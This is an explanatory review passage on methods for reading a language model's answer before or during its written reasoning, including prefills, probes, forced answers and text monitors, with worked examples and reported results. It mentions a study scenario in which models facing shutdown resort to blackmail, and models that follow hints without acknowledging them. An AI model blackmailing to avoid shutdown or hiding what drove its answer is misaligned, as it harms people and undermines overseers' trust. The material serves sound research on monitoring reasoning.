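### Checking the log-probability of a prefill

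To measure how likely a model was to write a given prefill, researchers feed the text in one token at a time, note the probability the model gave to each token, and average the natural logarithms:

mean log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and n is the number of tokens. Li and colleagues used this formula to score the rest of each memorised phrase after different prefills. It can also score the prefill itself.

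Take two invented prefills for the Mbappé question, "The answer is B." and "Verdict rendered: option B". Suppose that each has five tokens, with these made-up probabilities:

| Prefill | Token probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is B. | 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 | −2.74 | −0.55 |
| Verdict rendered: option B | 0.001, 0.002, 0.40, 0.05, 0.60 | −17.55 | −3.51 |

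The means correspond to typical token probabilities of about 58% and 3%. To interpret them, the researcher needs a sample of the model's own output. Suppose 200 five-token openings from ordinary runs mostly score between −1.4 and −0.1. "The answer is B." falls well inside that range and "Verdict rendered: option B" far outside it. In both cases, the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.60 after the preceding words, so the difference comes entirely from the wording around it.

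The sample must come from the same position in the response. Models tend to spread probability over more options at the start of a sentence than at the end, so a natural opening can score lower than a natural ending. The settings used to compute the probabilities must also match.

An average can hide one very unlikely token. If nine tokens in a ten-token prefill each have a probability of 0.95 and the other has a probability of 0.001, the mean log-probability is −0.74, which would pass in this example. The unlikely token could be a closing tag in the middle of a calculation, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments, so it is worth checking the lowest token probability as well as the mean. Even a good score shows only that the model might have written the text, not how the text affects what comes next.

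### Soft and hard prefills

Researchers can choose how tightly a prefill constrains the model. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on tasks that a model could either solve directly or hand to a software tool, such as a calculator. The researchers used a probe on the activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether the model needed the tool, then inserted one of two prefills depending on the prediction.

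The soft prefill was a sentence in the model's voice. If the probe predicted that the model could solve the question without a tool, the sentence was "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it said that the question required a tool. The model could still do the opposite in both cases. The hard prefill began the required output, either by opening an answer box for a direct answer or by starting the structured text that the software expects for a tool call.

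The table gives accuracy and total tool calls on 2,250 tasks, with the probe's threshold set to 0.5:

| Model | Soft: accuracy | Soft: calls | Hard: accuracy | Hard: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.3% | 2,128 | 85.7% | 2,275 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.5% | 1,309 | 81.7% | 1,185 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.4% | 1,227 | 87.9% | 1,198 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 1,155 | 84.1% | 1,064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7% | 2,381 | 69.6% | 2,105 |
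| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.3% | 2,871 | 56.0% | 1,830 |

For the Qwen models, soft prefills gave better accuracy than hard prefills at a similar number of calls. Sun and colleagues say this is because the model could override the probe's wrong predictions. A hard prefill also makes the model answer at once, so some of the lost accuracy may come from skipping any working the model would have written before answering.

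Llama-3.3-70B largely did not follow the soft prefill. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 added the sentence about solving the problem directly to more tasks, but the number of calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804. With hard prefills, the number of calls fell from 3,609 to 366, and accuracy dropped from 79% to 34%.

But the soft prefill did affect Llama-3.3-70B. With no prefill, the model made 4,377 calls and got 83% of the tasks right. With a soft prefill, it made about a third fewer calls and got 88% to 89% right at every threshold. Inserting a sentence seems to have mattered more than which sentence was inserted. Testing a neutral sentence in the same position would show how much of the change came from the interruption alone.

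Soft and hard prefills each have a weakness as ways to find a model's early answer. After a soft prefill, the model may write more reasoning before it answers, so its answer no longer comes directly from the early state. A hard prefill gets an answer immediately but may force the model into a format it would not have chosen at that point.

### Resampled sentences and edited ones

The same problem arises when researchers insert a sentence into the middle of a trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding reasoning, and off-policy if not. The researchers compared the two in two scenarios where models had access to compromising private information. In one, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair, and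 some models respond with blackmail. In the other, they measured whistleblowing.

The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took the rest from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. To get on-policy sentences, they stopped the trace at a chosen point and had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences. They kept those close in meaning to the intended sentence, as measured by the similarity of their vector representations.

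Off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models went on to blackmail or whistleblow. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. Even sentences from the same model had little effect when they came from another run. Their style presumably matched, so their weak effect seems to be due to a lack of connection to the reasoning just before them.

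Macar and colleagues also examined the text immediately around each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on that text, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. But handwritten and resampled sentences were followed by a change of plan at almost the same rate, 64.7% and 67.4%. In the whistleblowing scenario, these rates differed more, at 78.5% and 87.4%. Handwritten sentences therefore often changed the next few words without changing the final action, which fits their view that models tend to correct such edits.

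Another explanation is that the resampled sentences contained more information. A model asked to continue its own reasoning might write, "This would be wrong, so I should contact the CEO instead." That sentence expresses an ethical concern and also adds a new plan. It could pass a similarity filter as an example of ethical concern, and the plan might account for much of its effect. To rule this out, researchers would need to match the sentences on every proposal they contain, as well as on general meaning.

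When researchers insert text they wrote themselves and find no effect on the answer, the result is hard to interpret. The written reasoning may have no influence on the answer in general, or the inserted sentence may have had no effect only because it did not fit the rest of the reasoning. Many studies that edit or replace a whole trace have this problem.

### The cost of using only natural text

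On-distribution prefills limit what a researcher can test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether text favouring A can change the answer on questions where the model prefers B. One in five of the model's openings favours A on questions where it is undecided, but only one in a thousand does where it is nearly certain. If the researcher samples 50 openings per question and drops any question with none favouring A, the test will leave out most of the questions on which the model is nearly certain.

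This procedure keeps almost every question on which the model is undecided, since the chance of finding a suitable opening is 1 − 0.8⁵⁰, or more than 99.9%. It keeps only about 5% of the questions on which the model is nearly certain (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If the prefills then change most answers, early answers will look weak, but the researcher has already removed most of the questions on which the model had a strong early answer.

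Filtering by log-probability introduces the same bias. Suppose the prefill in the worked example is "The answer is A." instead of "The answer is B." If the model gives A a probability of 0.35, the mean log-probability is −0.66 and the prefill passes. If it gives A a probability of 0.001, the mean is −1.83 and the prefill fails. The wording is the same in both cases, so the second prefill fails only because the model strongly favours B, which is what the researcher wants to study.

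Resampling has less of this problem within a single trace. All the candidate sentences follow the same text, so the activations before them are identical, and random sampling determines which one the model writes. The bias arises when the researcher drops questions or positions that yielded no suitable candidate. Reporting how many were dropped, and how strongly the model favoured its answer in those cases, would let readers judge how far the result applies.

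Even when the inserted content has to be something the model would not write, the words around it can be natural. The experimenter can keep a common phrase such as "The answer is", change only the letter, and report that letter's probability separately. Wang and colleagues inserted both text that opposed the model's usual choice and text that argued for it. If the model hesitates or returns to reasoning after both kinds of text, the insertion itself is a likely cause. If it does so only after the opposing text, the conflict with its usual choice is a more likely cause.

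## Probes that read the answer before reasoning starts

A probe lets researchers look for an early answer without inserting any text. They run the model as usual, save its activations just before the reasoning starts, and train a small classifier to predict the final answer from them. Since nothing interrupts the run, the model goes on to reason from the same activations the researchers saved.

### Training a probe on the model's own answers

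Cox and colleagues did this for four kinds of question with two possible answers, including the sports questions that the Mbappé example comes from. Their prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before any reasoning. For each question, they saved the activations at the colon, let the model reason, and recorded its answer. They trained the probe on 500 questions of each kind and tested it on another 500. They needed separate test questions because an activation vector contains thousands of numbers, so a classifier can fit 500 questions almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones.

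They also randomized the order of the options and converted each letter the model chose into the answer it stood for. For the Mbappé question, the label would be "yes, plausible" whether that option was A or B.

The probe's training label is the model's own final answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a model is going to say, wrongly, that the Mbappé sentence is implausible, the probe should predict "implausible". If the probe were trained on correct answers instead, predicting "plausible" would count as a success, but this might mean only that the activations contain facts about football that the model never uses.

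A probe can be trained to predict either the model's answer or the correct answer, and these labels differ only on questions the model gets wrong. If the model gets 95% of the questions right, the two kinds of probe are trained on almost the same labels. Researchers have to look at the model's errors to find out which answer a probe predicts.

### A difference-of-means probe in two dimensions

Cox and colleagues used one of the simplest probes. It takes the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracts the average for those it answered "no":

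w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new question with activation x, the probe computes the cosine similarity between x and w:

score = (x · w) / (length of x × length of w)

Here x · w means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. The score is 1 if x points the same way as w and −1 if it points the opposite way.

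Take an invented model whose activations have only two numbers. In training, two questions with activations (9, 3) and (11, 1) led to "yes", and two with (7, 3) and (9, 5) led to "no". The averages are (10, 2) and (8, 4), so w is (2, −2), with a length of 2.83. The probe then scores four test questions:

| Question | Activation x | x · w | Length of x | Score | Model's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
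| 1 | (10, 1) | 18 | 10.05 | 0.63 | yes |
| 2 | (9, 4) | 10 | 9.85 | 0.36 | yes |
| 3 | (8, 3) | 10 | 8.54 | 0.41 | no |
| 4 | (7, 5) | 4 | 8.60 | 0.16 | no |

All four scores are positive because every activation has a large first number, whatever the answer. A researcher who took any positive score to mean "yes" would get two of the four wrong. But the scores are still informative, since "yes" questions tend to rank higher than "no" questions.

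### What AUC measures

Researchers usually measure that ranking with the AUC, or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question, with ties counting as half. The example has four pairs of one "yes" and one "no" question. Question 1 scores higher than both 3 and 4, while question 2 scores higher than 4 but not 3. The "yes" question therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

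A probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. AUC doesn't require a cutoff, and it doesn't rise just because one answer is more common than the other. If a model answers "yes" to 95 out of 100 questions, a probe that always predicts "yes" is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

Cox and colleagues' probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. They did less well on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help the models most.

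### Other ways to read the same state

A logistic probe also uses a single direction, but learns it by fitting. It turns each activation x into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)), and training adjusts the direction w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe can therefore rely on a small but very consistent difference that a comparison of averages would give little weight. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a logistic tool-call probe. In their main tests, its AUC before the first reasoning token was above 0.9 for both models and both benchmarks.

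The logit lens needs no training. It passes the activations from a middle layer directly to the model's output layer, which produces a ranking of possible next words. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B in which the answer was Canberra. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34 onwards, and a related tool called the J-lens did so from layer 25. The model later mentioned Australia in its reasoning.

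A lens can miss an early answer because it ranks candidates for the next word, and after a prompt that asks for reasoning, the next word is more likely to be "First" than "yes". *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) distinguishes, for models that process images and text, the probability that the next token is the letter A from the probability that the model will answer A after writing a rationale. A trained probe avoids this problem because it is trained to predict the answers the model gives after reasoning, but it shows only that those answers are decodable.

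Some decoders are themselves language models, trained to answer questions in ordinary English about activations taken from another run. LatentQA did this in 2024, and Activation Oracles extended the method to a wider range of tasks in 2025. These decoders need no new training for each experiment, but their answers can depend heavily on how the researcher words the question.

### A decoder and the car wash question

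Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives the example of a user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and thinking mode made little difference. Thinking mode had seemed to help when traces were limited to 1,024 tokens, but only because the limit cut off many of them before the model could give a wrong answer. The apparent improvement disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

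Jo then chose 16 runs that ended in "walk" and 6 that ended in "drive", and used a decoder on their activations. As a check, Jo first tested the decoder on the "walk" runs, using activations that included the recommendation itself. The decoder got only 2 of 16 right when asked what answer the model was going to give, and 11 right when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

The second wording pushes the decoder to choose one of the two options even when the activations contain nothing relevant. On unrelated prompts about subjects such as philosophy and recipes, the decoder answered "walk" in 4 of 23 usable readings, so its default was "drive". Just before the model wrote its recommendation, the decoder answered "walk" much more often, in 15 of 22 runs. Nearby words do not fully explain this increase. Eight of the passages Jo tested contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk",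 and the decoder still answered "walk" for five of them.

This is weak evidence that the answer precedes the reasoning, because in thinking mode the point just before the recommendation comes after the whole trace. At the start of the model's turn, before any reasoning, the decoder answered "walk" in only 6 of the 16 "walk" runs, compared with 4 of the 23 other runs. On the one-sided test Jo used for the later position, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

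The decoder also failed to separate runs that ended in "drive" from those that ended in "walk". Just before the recommendation, its output was "walk" in 5 of the 6 "drive" runs and 10 of the 16 "walk" runs. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. Another possible explanation is that the decoder picked up the topic of a short trip, which the unrelated prompts did not share. The results come from one model and one question, and Jo describes them as preliminary.

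### Hints and motivated reasoning

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer, rather than the answer itself. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then with a hint for each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt that marked that option as correct, or an earlier reply in which the model had supposedly chosen it.

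Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the runs and used three main labels for the responses. A response is *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it chose that option both with and without the hint, and *resistant* if it kept a different answer despite the hint. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded traces containing words such as "hint" or "expert" to focus on cases where the model did not acknowledge the hint's influence.

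Probes applied just before the reasoning began distinguished motivated responses from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. In a narrower test with only motivated and aligned responses, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which was given the prompt, the whole trace and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano. But GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger monitor might have detected more from the same text.

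These nonlinear probes compared each new activation with those from training and learned which directions to emphasise in the comparison. They mostly outperformed linear probes, especially on activations from before the reasoning, so the information they used may not lie along a single direction like w in the example above.

A probe could reach a high AUC here by detecting the model's uncertainty about the question, because a model may follow hints mainly when it has no clear answer of its own. A high AUC therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had already settled on the hinted option.

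Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option itself. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions with the expert hint, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell in the middle to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. The high accuracy at the start is expected, because the prompt contains the hinted letter. The rise near the end does not prove that the hint determined the answer, because at the end of the trace the probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it.

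### Forecasts before the reasoning begins

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to predict events. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing. The prompt usually included summaries of news articles, and the model had to give a short answer and the probability that it was right. A matching answer is more informative than on a multiple-choice question because there are no listed options to guess from.

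To find out how much of a forecast came before the reasoning, researchers gave Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning block followed by the tag that opens the answer. This immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of news questions unlike those it was trained on. The confidence it stated without reasoning also correlated with the confidence it stated after reasoning, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.90. Some of that correlation probably comes from differences in question difficulty, since a model can be more confident about easy questions whether or not it reasons.

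The researchers could study the immediate answers without generating them. With the same prefill, a single pass through the model gave answer probabilities that closely matched the frequencies from repeated sampling (a correlation of 0.98). Because these probabilities come from the model's own output, they are evidence that the early state, together with the prefill, is sufficient to produce the answer.

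Reasoning mostly strengthened the leading answer. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 72% of the time and corrected it only 4% of the time. These shared errors suggest that the two answers are linked, although a misleading article in the prompt could cause the same error twice. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by 1.9 percentage points.

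Sarfati and colleagues also measured how widely the model spread its probability across its eight likeliest immediate answers. They used the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. They divided the questions into thirds by entropy:

| Entropy of the immediate answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
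| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They conclude that reasoning helps in the middle group and barely helps in the high one, but the gain was about 4 percentage points in both. The practical result is stronger. A classifier that used the entropy and similar signals to decide when to skip reasoning cut generated tokens by 30% to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Confidence and calibration

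Sarfati and colleagues used another set of probes, on the 8B version of the forecaster, to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct. They wanted to improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results, which they measured with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they grouped forecasts by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 80% confident in half its forecasts and gets 60% of those right, and is 40% confident in the other half and gets 40% of those right, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

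The probe's error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the stated probability was about 93%, the model was right only 70% of the time. But the probe and the stated probabilities had almost the same AUC, about 0.76, so they were about equally good at ranking forecasts by reliability. The stated probabilities were too high mainly at the top of the scale, and adjusting them might close much of the gap in error. In a separate test on competition maths, which used a version of Qwen3-8B trained to output its confidence, the adjusted confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

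The forecasting probe with the 0.044 error read activations late in the reasoning. Probes at the end of the prompt also reached an AUC of about 0.76 for correctness, which suggests that most of the ranking information was present before the model wrote anything. But those activations are the same in every run of a question, so the early probe can only identify questions the model tends to get right. It might do this by detecting whether the answer appears in the news articles, which it could do even if the model hadn't settled on an answer. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions where the answer appeared and on 26% to 33% of the others.

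### Removing evidence from the prompt

The researchers then tested whether the written reasoning reflected the evidence behind a forecast. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time from the prompt, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of these, the model's stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt.

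They measured change by the overlap in words and character sequences, so they could miss a change to one important sentence in a trace whose wording stayed mostly the same. They also averaged only three runs for each probability, so some of the shifts of more than five points may be due to chance.

The probe followed these shifts better than the text did. Across the removals and a second experiment with fabricated articles, the size of the probe's change had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the stated probability. In the removal experiment, the correlation for the text was 0.22. The probe still moved in the right direction in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning showed no change.

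The fabricated articles had a more visible effect. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it openly on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

### How the state changes during reasoning

Forecasting may be unusual in how little the reasoning adds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, studied logic puzzles and maths problems, where models gain much more from writing out their work. They compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from the original pre-trained model to versions trained to reason. A probe read the last layer at the final token of the prompt and predicted the correct answer. The table shows the largest gain of any later version over the original, with ranges for different formats and difficulty levels:

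| Task | Gain in probe accuracy before reasoning | Gain in accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra logic puzzles | 1.6 to 5.3 points | 12.8 to 33.2 points |
| MuseD deductions | 0 to 3.6 points | 11.2 to 20.0 points |
| MATH problems | 10.8 to 12.1 points | 49.1 to 54.3 points |
| HaluEval factual questions | 2.4 to 4.2 points | 10.8 to 32.2 points |

Post-training therefore did little to make the correct answer easier to read from the initial state, except in maths, where the gain was moderate. Probe accuracy could not improve on the easier MuseD problems because it was already 100% on the original model.

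The larger change came while the models were writing. Zhang and colleagues tracked the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer on hard puzzles and maths problems. The probabilities before and after the reasoning were only weakly related (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.30). The probability before the reasoning barely predicted whether the model's written answer would be right (AUCs of 0.51 to 0.59), while the probability afterwards was a better predictor (0.62 to 0.90). On the factual questions, probe accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout.

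The content of the reasoning seems to drive this shift. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, repeated copies of the question, or reasoning about another problem, the probe did not become more accurate. When they gave the model reasoning written by another model, its representations moved closer to the other model's.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on reasoning tasks the final answer is largely independent of the initial state. This appears to contradict Cox and colleagues, but the two studies used different tasks, labels and layers. Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logical deduction, the task most like Zhang and colleagues' puzzles. Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on correct answers, so it was not designed to detect a wrong early answer, even one the model kept to the end. They also probed only the last layer, whereas Cox and colleagues used whichever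 layer worked best.

Researchers could make a direct comparison by training two probes on the same activations from the hard puzzles, one to predict the correct answers and one to predict the models' own answers. If only the second probe worked, the models' early answers would be readable but often wrong. If neither probe worked, the activations probably did not yet contain the answer in a form these probes could read.

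## Following the answer as the reasoning is written

A probe at the end of the prompt gives a single reading, before the model has written anything. To find out when the answer stops changing, researchers take readings at many points in the same reasoning trace. Most use forced answers, which need no training and come from the model's own output.

### Cutting a trace at set points

Researchers let the model answer normally and save the whole trace. They then copy the trace up to a chosen point, add the tag that closes the reasoning and the start of an answer, and record the probability of each option as the next token. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues and Datta and colleagues both used the opening `{"answer": "`, so the next token should be a letter. Repeating this at many points gives a series of forced answers for one trace.

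Here is an invented series for an eight-sentence trace on the Mbappé question:

| Sentences kept | Probability of A | Probability of B | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | B |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | B |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.96 | B |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.97 | B |

The answer last changes at the third sentence, so five of the eight sentences come after it has reached its final value. But the switch to A lasted for only one cut. Datta and colleagues smooth their series by accepting a new answer only once it has lasted for several consecutive cuts. With a threshold of three cuts, the switch to A disappears, so the answer never changes and all eight sentences look redundant.

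Smoothing can also remove a real correction. If the forced answer changes from A to B only in the last two sentences, the smoothed series ends at A, even though the model's final answer is B.

### Three ways to predict the final answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer from a partial trace: a probe on the activations and a monitor that read the text so far. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the answer the reasoning seemed to be leading to, or gave "N/A" if the text did not yet point to one. The two main models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, answered 5,280 questions from MMLU-Redux and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, all with four options.

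The probe had to work at any point in a trace, however long. A probe that reads only the latest token does badly at this, because that token might be a comma or part of a formula. Boppana and colleagues instead used an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations of all the tokens so far:

weight of token t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ exp(q · x_s)

Here x_t is the activation vector of token t, q is a vector that the probe learns, and the sum runs over every token up to the cut. If 99 tokens have the same score and one scores 6 higher, that one gets about 80% of the weight. The probe can therefore put most of the weight on the few tokens that carry information about the answer. A linear classifier then turns the weighted average into a probability for each option.

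On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the attention probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on single tokens got 32%, where guessing would get about 25%. This is consistent with the success of Cox and colleagues' single-token probes, which read only the last token of the prompt, not tokens within the trace. Training may also explain part of the linear probe's low accuracy, because it used settings that Boppana and colleagues had tuned for the attention probe. The attention probe's own accuracy fell to 26% when they lowered its learning rate too far.

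They also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This is a weak check, because no probe trained on random labels could learn to predict the model's real answers. Han and colleagues raise a different concern, that a probe in the middle of a trace may detect something the model is about to write rather than the final answer.

### The gap between the activations and the text

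The monitor lagged furthest behind the probe and the forced answers on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its final answer can already be read with high confidence. They add on their project page that they do not mean the model is being deceptive.

To put a number on this, they compared how fast the accuracies rose. They divided the traces into steps of 5% of their length, fitted a smooth curve to each accuracy, and averaged the absolute difference between the slopes:

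| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace and the monitor's rises from 45% to 95%, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.5 and the measure is 0.4. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the measure is zero. It is also zero if the probe goes from 50% to 90% while the monitor goes from 20% to 60%, even though the probe is 30 points ahead throughout. A low value therefore shows only that the two accuracies rose at a similar rate.

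The two question sets differ sharply for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the measure falls by only about half. The probe used on GPQA-Diamond was trained on MMLU-Redux, and it averaged only 51% on GPQA-Diamond for GPT-OSS. Poor transfer cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the same pattern appears in the forced answers, which need no training.

The monitor's instructions may have widened the early gap. They were to treat a review of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the probe and the forced answer always produced a letter. A monitor that guessed more readily, or a more capable one, might have found the answer sooner in the same text.

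How early the answer is readable also depends on the model. In the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55% in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to 73% in the largest (32 billion). A small model may need to reason through a question that the full DeepSeek-R1 can answer from memory.

Forced answers were less reliable in the distilled models. In the two largest, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, even though the model was getting closer to its answer. Boppana and colleagues suspect that a forced answer at that stage relies too much on whatever calculation the model was doing when the trace was cut off. This fits the evidence that inserting a closing tag does not always end the reasoning.

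### Backtracking and changes of confidence

A reasoning trace often contains phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If models wrote these phrases just as often when the probe detected no doubt, the phrases would be a poor guide to what was happening inside the model. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every step where DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself, questioned an earlier step or had a new insight. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, which was 215 of 522 on MMLU-Redux.

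These confident traces contained 0.020 such turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. In both cases, turning points were about twice as common when the probe's confidence was lower. In the abstract, Boppana and colleagues write that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe, which is a stronger claim than these rates support.

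The timing within a trace was less clear. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a sharp change in the probe's confidence as at other times. This relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS tended to reconsider in its written reasoning before the probe's confidence changed. The results also varied with the length of the window and the size of the change that counted as sharp.

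Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show that the probe's prediction can stay the same or change as the model reasons. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Meanwhile, the probe stayed above 90% for the same option. On a question about Python 3, the probe rose to 90% for option B, which uses Python 2 syntax. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

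### Controls for length and style

Forced answers could improve along a trace just because the prompt gets longer or looks more like reasoning. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested this on three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models. They used GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with up to ten options, and cut each trace at every tenth of its length. At each cut they also replaced the partial trace with other text of the same length. The table shows how much the full-length text changed accuracy compared with no reasoning, with the range across models and question sets:

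| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

Neither the length nor the style of a reasoning trace helped much on its own. The shuffled tokens probably helped a little because they still contained key terms and perhaps the answer. The losses from traces about other questions are harder to interpret, because a model would never write such text at that point and the mismatch may affect its answer.

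With the original traces, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from between 31% and 42% without reasoning to between 49% and 73% with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the tokens. These late gains don't rule out early answers, because Ballon and colleagues scored the forced answers against the correct option. When a model gives the same wrong answer from the first token to the last, it adds nothing to the measured accuracy, even though its answer never changes.

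With their method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell between the 90% cut and the end of the trace because 27% of its traces contained a command for boxing the answer, which pushed the forced answer towards "A". Researchers can check for this formatting problem by forcing an answer after the complete trace and comparing it with the answer the model gave on its own.

### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues counted changes in the forced answer after every sentence, on four kinds of task. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

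| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed after smoothing | Average changes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.2 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.6 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.9 |
| Numeric maths answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.2 |

In the abstract, they report that this model's answer changed on only 32% of questions. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, which included 1,000 tool choices and 500 maths problems. The answer never changed on 8% to 31% of the maths problems, depending on which of the tested models was used. They also judged search queries leniently, counting two differently worded queries as the same answer if a measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.9.

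Answers changed more often on harder questions. On GPQA-Diamond, 36% of answers never changed, compared with 27% on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on which the model scored only 5.2%, 39% never changed. At least 87% of those unchanged answers must have been wrong, so a stable answer doesn't show that the model knew the answer all along.

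Together with Boppana and colleagues' results, this suggests that answers settle early when a model can recall them or choose from a short list, and later when it has to combine several steps. Some of the pattern may come from the answer format, though. A guess at one of four letters is much more likely to match the final answer than a guess at a number, and most of the maths questions in these studies asked for a number.

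### Locating sub-answers in arithmetic

In multi-step arithmetic, researchers can follow each intermediate result as well as the final answer. A team at Tohoku University did this in two versions of the same study and reached different conclusions. The problems involved only single-digit values. A typical one was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three solved examples, the model wrote out the steps, including B = 5, and ended with A = 6.

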